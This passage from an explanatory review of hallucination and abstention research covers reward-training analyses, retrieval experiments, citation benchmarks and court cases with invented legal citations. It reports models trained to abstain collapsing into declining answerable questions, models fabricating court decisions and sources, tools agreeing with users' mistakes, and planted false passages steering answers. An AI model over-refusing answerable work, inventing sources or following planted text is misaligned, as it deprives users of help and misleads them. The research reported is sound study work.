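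Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyze the problem mathematically. Suppose the model answers a question with probability a and is right with probability q when it answers. With a penalty of λ for errors, the training signal that changes its tendency to answer is proportional to

a(1 − a) × [q − λ(1 − q)]

Suppose λ = 3 and there are two equally common kinds of question, an easier kind that the model gets right 90% of the time and a harder kind that it gets right 40% of the time. The bracket is 0.6 for the easier kind and −1.4 for the harder kind, which averages to −0.4. If the model could learn a separate tendency to answer for each kind, it would learn to answer the easier questions and decline the harder ones. But if training mostly adjusts a tendency shared by both kinds, the model learns to decline both.

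As the model answers less often, the factor a(1 − a) shrinks, from 0.25 when it answers half the questions to about 0.01 when it answers 1% of them. The signal that could restore the useful answers therefore fades. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but it cannot be relied on to prevent the collapse, because Che and colleagues prove that its restoring force contains the same factor and fades too. Meanwhile, the average score rises from below zero toward zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

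GRPO can also change the effective penalty, because it divides each score's distance from the group's average by the standard deviation. In a group with seven abstentions and one answer, the answer then has a value of √7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whether the original penalty was 1, 3 or 9. When answers are this rare, a penalty of 3 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering is 50% instead of 75%.

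Collapse isn't automatic, and Wei and colleagues' models kept answering many questions. In theory, collapse requires that answering everything would lose points on average and that questions share the mechanism that controls abstention. The proof's extension to whole responses does not cover an ordinary transformer, which uses the same weights for answers and refusals. But Che and colleagues also observed collapse in practice. Within ten training steps, penalized models stopped answering questions they could still solve.

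The proposed solution is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Part of its score is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, this part is highest when c equals the true probability of being right. After training, the developer sets a confidence threshold and withholds answers that fall below it.

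In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept abstention in training but changed what the training maximizes. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention c, so answering scores better on average only when the chance of being right exceeds c. Standard methods were very sensitive to this value. In a maze where an agent could head for the goal or retreat to a safe square, the agent stopped using the safe square at c = 0.1 and always retreated at every tested value from 0.3 up. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to abstain on every mathematics problem when c was 0.4.

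Instead of the average score, Arora and colleagues maximize

(1 − c) log P(right) + c log(1 − P(wrong))

The first logarithm falls steeply as the probability of a right answer approaches zero, so a model that almost always abstains still receives a strong signal to try. For a single question that the model gets right with probability q when it tries, the expression is highest if the model always tries when q is at least c and tries with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q) when q is lower. At c = 0.8 and q = 0.1, that means trying 22% of the time, whereas a model that maximized the average score would never try. The new method therefore avoids collapse, but the model still guesses some of the time.

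They trained one model to follow five levels of caution, each with its own instruction. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious level reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%. Right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. Since at most 20.9% of the answers were right to begin with, the model lost at least about 15% of its right answers. At that level, it abstained on at least 73% of the problems, and at most two-thirds of the answers it gave were right, which is a large improvement but short of the 80% reliability suggested by c = 0.8.

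Arora and colleagues compared their method with one that closely resembles Che and colleagues' solution, in which the model reports its confidence and a threshold determines whether it answers. On mathematics problems, Arora and colleagues' method gave more right answers at a lower error rate in both sizes of model they tested. This is evidence against removing abstention from training, but it comes from only two small models and one subject.

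Rewarding caution can also increase success. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, where the safe fallback was to avoid mines without finishing the puzzle. Giving half a point for this outcome raised the share of completed puzzles from 67.4% to 77.4% and reduced the share in which the model hit a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%. They suggest that avoiding risky moves left the model in positions from which it could still finish. Caution has no such benefit when the model answers a factual question in one step.

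### Models that notice a gap and answer anyway

As in AbstentionBench, a model's reasoning may mention that information is missing, yet the model may still answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave two reasoning models questions with missing information and had another model check whether the reasoning mentioned the gap and whether the final reply abstained. Before further training, the tested version of DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the gap in 45.3% of cases but abstained in only 18.6%.

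Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, trains the model to first decide whether the question is answerable, and to stop and abstain if it decides it isn't. They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a prompt that told the model to check for missing information first. The last column of the table covers questions that do contain enough information.

| Model and method | Notices the gap | Abstains | Right on answerable questions |
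|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, ordinary training | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 30B, prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, ordinary training | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
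| Qwen3 30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

Judge-Then-Solve nearly eliminated cases in which the model detected a gap but answered anyway, partly because the required format makes the model stop once it judges a question unanswerable. Qwen trained with the method was no better at detecting gaps than Qwen given the prompt, and it still missed 27% of them. The method also caused over-abstention. Both models attempted every answerable question before training, but afterward DeepSeek declined 7.6% of them and Qwen 5.3%.

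A shorter chain of reasoning may help a model act on what it notices. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* reports that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing. The rest gave them room to invent an assumption and continue. The study's scoring rule penalizes this remainder:

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

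Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer or a proper abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies the missing information. If that sentence is the 5th of 20 and the model then abstains, the score is 0.625. If the model stops after sentence 6 instead, the score is about 0.92. A model could also raise its score by mentioning the missing information later, but the trained models generally shortened their reasoning instead.

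The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points, and accuracy on answerable ones fell by 3 points. Scoring only the final reply also improved abstention but lowered accuracy by 2 points. The main advantage of the more complex rule was therefore that it shortened the reasoning by 44% on average. A simple penalty on length shortened the reasoning even more but reduced accuracy by 9 points.

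### Whether abstention carries over to new questions

A model trained to abstain on trivia might still guess at questions it can't answer in medicine or mathematics, or it might start declining problems it can solve. Wei and colleagues tested this by giving their CRAG-trained models GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training on CRAG | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
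| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, three scores | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels made the model decline almost everything, including the many problems it could previously solve. Fine-tuning on correct answers also destroyed most of its mathematical ability, so fine-tuning did harm beyond over-abstention. Reinforcement learning with three scores preserved the model's mathematical ability and slightly reduced wrong answers. In this test, the training method mattered at least as much as whether the model was taught to abstain.

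Arora and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction. They trained a model on mathematics and gave it questions from AbstentionBench, which also covers subjects such as history and medicine. Its F1 score for abstention was 0.472 when it was instructed to be fairly bold and 0.677 when it was instructed to be very cautious, so the instruction affected abstention outside mathematics. An existing Qwen model of the same size scored 0.590, but this comparison is less informative because the two models received different post-training.

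Gu and colleagues trained their models mostly on mathematics and also tested them on other subjects, but their main results combine all the subjects. The study of efficient reasoning trained and tested its models on different questions from the same two benchmarks, so its gains are weaker evidence of transfer.

Learning to abstain for one reason may not teach a model to abstain for another. When a question contains enough information, Gu and colleagues' scoring gives 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for an abstention. A model trained this way learns to decline problems with missing details, but it also learns to guess when a question is complete and it doesn't know the answer. If someone asked for Mila Dimitrova's birthday, the model would score higher by inventing a date than by abstaining. Refusal training can fail to transfer even to questions about a different attribute, as it did in Wang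 and colleagues' experiments.

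## Retrieval experiments: what supplied documents change

Abstention training can stop a model from inventing a birthday for Mila Dimitrova, but it can't supply the real date. Retrieval grounding can supply the date if somebody has published it. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 as *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG).

### From a question to a document

A typical system works in four steps:

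1. **Query.** The system turns the user's question into a search, such as "Mila Dimitrova date of birth".
2. **Search.** A program scores stored passages by how well they match the query. Some programs count shared words and give rare words more weight. Others convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers and compare the lists, which lets them match "birthday" with "born on".
3. **Selection.** The system adds the passages with the highest scores to the prompt. Five is a common number.
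4. **Answer.** The model reads the question and the passages and writes a reply.

Some systems search for every question, and others let the model decide when to search. A search usually returns its best matches even if all of them are poor, and its scores measure only how relevant a passage is to the topic. Setiawan (2026) points out in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* that a false passage can therefore rank as high as a true one.

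A gap can survive this process in four ways:

- **Nothing found:** no passage contains anything about Dimitrova.
- **The wrong thing found:** a page gives the birthday of another Mila Dimitrova, or gives a false date for the right one.
- **Part of the answer found:** a staff page describes her job and mentions that she was born in May, but leaves out the day.
- **The document ignored:** a page gives the right date, and the model replies with a different one.

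### Deciding whether the text is enough

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote *Sufficient Context* to distinguish errors caused by poor search results from errors that models make with good ones. They define a supplied text as sufficient context for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. For a question about a birthplace, that answer has to be a place. A text that states only that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient for the question of where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

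The definition doesn't require A′ to be true, so a system can apply it without knowing the correct answer. But a page that gives a false birthday for Dimitrova also counts as sufficient.

The researchers labeled 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts by hand, marking whether each text was sufficient to answer its question, and then tried to reproduce the labels automatically. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of them. Checking whether the text contained the correct answer matched 81%, but this method requires already knowing the answer. Gemini then labeled three standard question sets, and found the supplied text insufficient for 55% of questions in Musique, where each question requires two to four linked facts.

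When the supplied text was insufficient to answer the question, the leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. Otherwise, they tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several facts. Joren and colleagues think most of the correct answers came from memory. Others came from lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions or from extrapolation. For example, one text stated that *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* is a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons. To name the original voice of the game's main character, a model had to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

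Supplying documents also made models abstain less.

| Model | Abstains without documents | Abstains with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

The number of correct answers rose, but some of the new answers were wrong. Gemini had declined every question when it had no documents, so all of its wrong answers with documents were new.

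Even when the text was sufficient, the models usually gave more wrong answers than abstentions. In some cases, the model had read the text correctly, but the text disagreed with the answer key. In others, the model failed to combine facts that were all in the text. Tamber, Bao and colleagues also report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models often contradict relevant text or add claims that it doesn't support. Better search can't correct these errors, because the models already have the relevant text.

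### Combining sufficiency with confidence

A system could abstain whenever the text is insufficient, but it would then withhold all the correct answers that models give in that situation. Joren and colleagues instead used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate whether an answer is wrong. It combines two signals in a weighted sum:

score = b₀ + b₁ × sufficient + b₂ × confidence

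Here *sufficient* is 1 or 0, and *confidence* is the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Training sets the weights b₀, b₁ and b₂. The system abstains if the score is below a threshold, which the developer can raise for medical questions and lower for casual ones.

The baseline system used confidence alone and answered the same share of questions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, adding the sufficiency label raised the share of Gemini's answers that were correct by over 5% when it answered about 70% of questions. The gain for the smaller Gemma 27B was over 10% at the strictest thresholds. For a system that answers 700 of 1,000 questions, a gain of five percentage points means 35 more correct answers and 35 fewer wrong ones.

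On Musique, Gemma answered only 18.4% of questions correctly, and the fitted value of b₁ was zero. The label added nothing because low confidence already predicted most of the errors. The researchers also tried fine-tuning models with "I don't know" as the target answer for some questions, but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

### Missing passages and false ones

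Setiawan tested whether an instruction to abstain protects against false documents as well as missing ones. He gave three small models, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the same questions with five passages each. In the *missing* condition, all five passages were related to the topic but lacked the answer. In the *misleading* condition, one passage had originally contained the answer, but a wrong name, year or number replaced it throughout. When the question was who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the edited passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. The other four passages lacked the answer, so nothing in the prompt contradicted the false one.

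The models were told to use only the supplied text and to abstain if the text didn't contain enough information. With the answer missing, no model replied to more than 1% of the questions. With the misleading passage, they replied to between 14% and 74% of the same questions, depending on the model and question set. Of these replies, 63% repeated the planted answer and only 3% gave the correct one.

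The table averages the results for five approaches. The last column covers questions that the model answered correctly when given good passages and the plain instruction to abstain, so the figure for that instruction is zero by definition.

| Approach | Answers with a misleading passage | Answers with good passages | Declines questions it can get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
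| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Instruction to reason first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Comparison with memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

A model that answered "Anne Archer" had arguably followed its instructions, because the prompt told it to rely on the passages and the edited passage is sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition. Setiawan similarly concludes that this kind of prompt makes a model check whether the text is sufficient but not whether it is correct. Reasoning about sufficiency first therefore helped little.

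The last two approaches use information from outside the passages by asking the model the same question without them. In the comparison with memory, the system abstains if the model is confident in its remembered answer and that answer differs from the one based on the passages. In the contradiction check, a separate model tests whether any passage contradicts the remembered answer. Both approaches blocked most of the false answers but also rejected many correct ones.

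Both approaches also depend on the model's memory, which is least reliable on the questions for which people most need documents. The three models could answer only 12% of the misleading condition's questions from memory. One model, when given no passages, declined to answer 95% of the questions in one set, so there was rarely an answer to compare. The contradiction check also failed when the model's answer from memory matched the wrong answer in the passage. Setiawan presents both as diagnostic tools and doesn't recommend them for products.

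### True documents about the wrong case

A document can also mislead without containing a false statement. A user might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, and the search might return the figure for 2016. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of passage with a false one that supports the same wrong answer. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option for insufficient information, and tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

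To isolate the effect of the passage, they counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without it. The table shows how often the models then switched to the wrong answer that the passage supported.

| Passages in the prompt | True passage about another case | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.2% | 75.4% |
| Correct passage, then misleading one | 0.5% | 3.9% |
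| Misleading passage, then correct one | 1.4% | 38.1% |

One model, OLMo 2 13B, accounts for much of the 29.2%. It followed the true but irrelevant passage 73% of the time, while the other five averaged 21%.

Adding a correct passage nearly eliminated the errors caused by a true passage about the wrong year or place. Those two passages don't conflict, so the model only has to pick the one that fits the question. A false passage contradicts the correct one, and the models often followed whichever came first. Search systems usually put the highest-scoring passage first, so a false passage that ranks above a correct one could cause many wrong answers. The models could answer these questions from memory. On questions they couldn't, they would have even less basis for choosing between conflicting passages.

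The models often failed to notice that a true passage was about another case. When the researchers asked separately whether such a passage applied to the question, the models rejected it only 62% of the time, although each passage stated its year, place or subject. Even where they rejected the passage, 20% of their answers to the question had followed it.

An instruction to use only applicable passages, and otherwise abstain, worked better here than Setiawan's instruction did against false passages. This is probably because a passage's mismatch with the case is visible in its text, whereas a false date looks just like a true one. When the only passage was about the wrong case, the instruction raised abstention from 12% to 78% and made the wrong answer about half as common. But it also reduced correct answers from 57% to 7%, because it ruled out answers from memory. Even when the only passage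 was the correct one, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3% with the instruction.

### Web search and citations in longer conversations

The experiments described so far used short questions and passages that the researchers had selected or written. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers, including some from models that ran their own web searches. They collected 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model read each conversation and wrote two follow-up questions, so every conversation had three turns. The researchers prompted the tested models to cite a source for each factual claim.

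Outside programming, the researchers checked the answers as follows:

1. A model extracts individual claims and their citations from the answer, and the researchers sample five claims per answer.
2. Another model searches the web for the cited source, in up to five rounds.
3. The system downloads web pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant parts of the text.
4. A judge model decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim.

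A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check, so a true statement with a wrong citation counts. In one example, an answer cited a real paper on the SimpleQA question set but described the set as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when its questions must have answers that don't change over time. For programming, a judge examined the whole answer and marked it as a hallucination if it used a package or function that doesn't exist.

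Two people also labeled about 120 of the claims. The system agreed with them 97% of the time on whether the source existed and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other 93% of the time on each question. The system therefore adds some error to the rates, mostly when deciding whether a source supports a claim.

Fan and colleagues ran two models both with and without search.

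| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that search cut Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate across the four subjects from around 60% to about 30%. The rate rose in two of the eight individual comparisons, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and by 3.3 points for Opus 4.5 on programming. Each legal figure is based on at most 1,500 claims and each programming figure on 600 answers, so both increases are within sampling error. The results suggest that search helps a lot in research and medicine,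 but they don't show that it does harm in legal cases or programming.

Joren and colleagues, who found that models give more wrong answers with documents, used a different measure from *HalluHard*. They counted wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declined, so the share rises when documents lead a model to answer wrongly instead of declining. *HalluHard* counts only the claims a model makes. Search can therefore make each claim more reliable while also leading the model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

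The test also favors search because it requires citations. Without search, a model has to recall titles and authors. With search, the share of claims on research questions with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share with content that the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

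The type of source may explain part of this difference. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Opus more encyclopedic pages. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, although the judge could. A model that has only a paper's title and a search excerpt can cite the paper correctly and still guess at its details.

A model also works from its own earlier replies. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the same conversation, and hallucination rates on the three subjects with citations rose from turn to turn. They fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

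In a separate experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues compared obscure real artworks and papers with invented ones. The models declined more often when the subject was invented and made up more answers when it was real but obscure. On the *HalluHard* leaderboard site, the researchers suggest that obscure subjects appear in the training data just enough to make a question seem answerable, but not enough for the model to answer it. These results are compatible with the correlation Jung and Gonen found between abstention on invented and rare subjects, but a low hallucination rate on invented names may understate how often a model hallucinates about rare ones.

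### Training a model to recall less

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that a model with fewer memorized facts is less likely to ignore a supplied document. They removed names from the training text, using a program that replaced each person, place or organization it recognized with a label such as PERSON184. Each name kept the same label throughout a document, so the text still showed who did what, but the model couldn't connect facts about a person across documents. Numbers and dates stayed in the text.

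The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch. Both models in a pair had the same design and the same amount of training text, but the second model's text had labels in place of names. When a user asks the second model a question, the system replaces the names in the question and any documents with labels, runs the model, and puts the original names back into the answer.

The table shows scores for a pair of models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. In the search tests, the system supplied Wikipedia passages.

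| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no documents | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| SQuAD, no documents | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| SQuAD, with the relevant passage | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| Natural Questions, with search | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, with search | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER, with search | 79.6 | 84.2 |

Cohen and colleagues describe the relative improvement with search as 20–25%. That fits Natural Questions (26%) and TriviaQA (20%), but the gain on FEVER, a test of whether evidence supports a claim, was only 6%. The model trained without names also abstained on 17–20% of questions in the three search tests, compared with 10–13% for the ordinary model.

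In another test, the models could choose whether to search. On Natural Questions, the model trained without names searched for more of the questions than the ordinary model did (56% against 41%) and gave unsupported answers to fewer (13.2% against 21.5%). It still did not search for 44% of the questions, even though it had almost no factual recall.

The main drawback is that the model can answer very little without documents. It also loses the clues in names, since it would receive "Mila Dimitrova" as a label like PERSON1 and could not infer her country from her surname, rightly or wrongly. The labels can also hide a connection that a document depends on, because "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" generally get different labels.

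The evidence comes from models with at most 3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text, far less than a commercial chatbot uses. The researchers also fine-tuned every model on training questions from each test. Replacing names with labels may make the tests easier, since the model can copy a single label instead of reproducing a name. Cohen and colleagues report that their results held when they varied how they applied the labels, and that other ways of corrupting the training text helped much less. Nobody has shown that the approach works in a large model, which may need knowledge about the world to interpret a document.

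### What still requires abstention

Retrieval can make up for missing training data if a correct document exists, the search finds it and the model reads it correctly. If no such document exists for Dimitrova's birthday, the only good response is to abstain, and a plain instruction was enough to make Setiawan's small models do so. Such an instruction can also work when the search finds only part of the answer, as in Mohammadi's pilot. The model should then give the part it has and state what is missing.

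Abstention is less reliable when the search returns the wrong information. A model can in principle detect that a page is about another year or person, though the models in *MisleadQA* often failed to. Detecting a false birthday requires a second source. If the two sources disagree and nothing favors either, the system should report the conflict rather than pick a date.

When a model ignores a correct document, abstaining would withhold an answer that is already in the prompt. The remedy is to compare the reply with the document before the user sees it.

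## Errors found in assistants people use

An error in everyday use leaves a record only if someone checks the answer and reports the mistake. Courts produce many such records because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases that a filing cites. Researchers, broadcasters and fact-checkers have also tested commercial products with their own questions.

### Court cases that do not exist

A US court citation has a fixed form. "Doo v. Packwood, 265 Cal.App.2d 752 (1968)" lists the two parties, then the volume, the series of law reports, the first page and the year. A model can learn this form from many examples and fill it in even when it has no matching case. The names in real cases follow patterns, but the page number is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday.

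The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, summarizes the order that a federal court in New York issued on 22 June 2023:

1. The injured man's lawyers needed precedents to stop the court from dismissing his claim. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT.
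2. They filed a document that cited at least six nonexistent decisions, complete with invented quotations.
3. The airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations. The lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written these too, and they cited further cases that did not exist.
4. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a false opinion.

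The six invented cases, which include "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" and "Martinez v. Delta Airlines", all pair a surname with a real airline. A model could compose such names from the pattern of real lawsuits against airlines, though the order doesn't establish that ChatGPT did so. The order does show that when a chatbot cites a decision, a detailed copy from the same chatbot is no evidence that the decision exists.

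### Counting the cases that courts catch

Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, generally lists a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. The list had 149 decisions in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it had 2,334 by 23 November 2026. About two-thirds of the decisions are from the United States, according to a breakdown of the October list by Vaquill, which sells legal research software. Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers.

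These figures can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If courts had caught 2,000 bad filings, the rate would be 20% if people had prepared 10,000 filings with AI, but 0.02% if they had prepared 10 million. The count also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge didn't mention, and it covers the United States better than other countries because American court records are easier to search. Even a complete count would measure two failures together, because a false citation reaches a court only when a model produces it and the person filing it doesn't check it.

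The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but part of the decline may be due to a delay in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database listed only 690 in mid-December 2025. Few of the other 254 can date from the last two weeks of that month, so most were added late, and the most recent totals will probably grow too.

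Researchers can avoid some of these problems by checking every reference in a known collection. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinations. The 111 million include references from earlier years, so these two figures don't give the rate for 2025. They also don't show how often chatbots invent references, because authors will have removed some false ones before publishing. The invented references disproportionately credited scholars who were already prominent, as one would expect if models fill in missing author names with ones that are common in their training data.

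### An audit of legal research tools

ChatGPT had no legal database to search in the *Mata* case. Companies that sell legal research tools have presented retrieval as the solution to hallucination, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims on three products between March and May 2024. A law journal published the study in 2025.

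They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so that they couldn't select questions the tools got wrong:

- **General legal research** (80 questions), including some from bar exam preparation.
- **Law that varies by place or has changed** (70), such as decisions that a later court overruled.
- **Facts about cases** (30), such as who wrote an opinion.
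- **False premises** (22), where the user has misunderstood the law.

Legal experts on the team graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citing anything. A second grader checked 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed on 85% of them. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out the incomplete answers.

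| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI only because it failed to fully answer so many questions. Westlaw's answers were the longest, with an average of 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for errors. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did when given no documents.

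The citations usually led to real cases, which is all the advertised promise strictly covers. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real 2010 case that another judge had decided. A program that only checks whether a citation exists would have accepted this one.

The tools displayed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could look for likely causes of the hallucinations. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. An answer can have more than one cause.

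| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw cited a Supreme Court case on loan fraud as holding the opposite of what the Court decided. The decision was in its database, so missing information can't explain the error.

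Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and state that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations. The products they tested are also out of date. Vaquill, a competitor of Westlaw and Lexis, reports that Westlaw declined to take part in a 2025 benchmark by Vals AI and that Lexis withdrew. Vaquill also says it could find no independent retest commissioned by either company.

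Evidence on newer legal products comes mostly from individual cases and vendors' own tests. In April 2026, a US appeals court found errors in a brief a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). Harvey, another vendor, tested AI-written briefs using real court records. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points their client didn't need to give up. These sources show that errors still occur in products newer than those from 2024, but they don't show how common the errors are.

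### News questions in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in 2025. For the study, 271 journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which of four assistants had written each one. The answers came from the assistants' free versions in May and June 2025, in response to 30 questions drawn from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?"

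They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. The accuracy column in the next table excludes errors in direct quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
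| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems but the fewest factual errors, so a count of all significant problems is a poor measure of how often an assistant makes false statements. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and it often credited a broadcaster without linking to any of that broadcaster's material. The prompts may have contributed to this, because each one asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible.

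The four assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (about 0.5%), a total that includes extra questions on local news, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, which were about six months apart. The questions and some product versions had changed, so this is only a rough sign of improvement. The broadcasters have a stake in the results because they were judging how other companies' products treated their work.

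### The same questions every day

The EBU and BBC study rated one answer per assistant to each question in each set of tests, so it could not show whether an assistant would give the same answer on another day. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded answers to 22 questions by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic topics. They also wrote reference answers for comparison, because a chatbot can be consistently wrong.

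Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims that circulate about the more sensitive topics. But some answers presented old policies or figures as current. Several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. The chatbots were also clearly inconsistent in a few cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

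### Which errors come from sparse data

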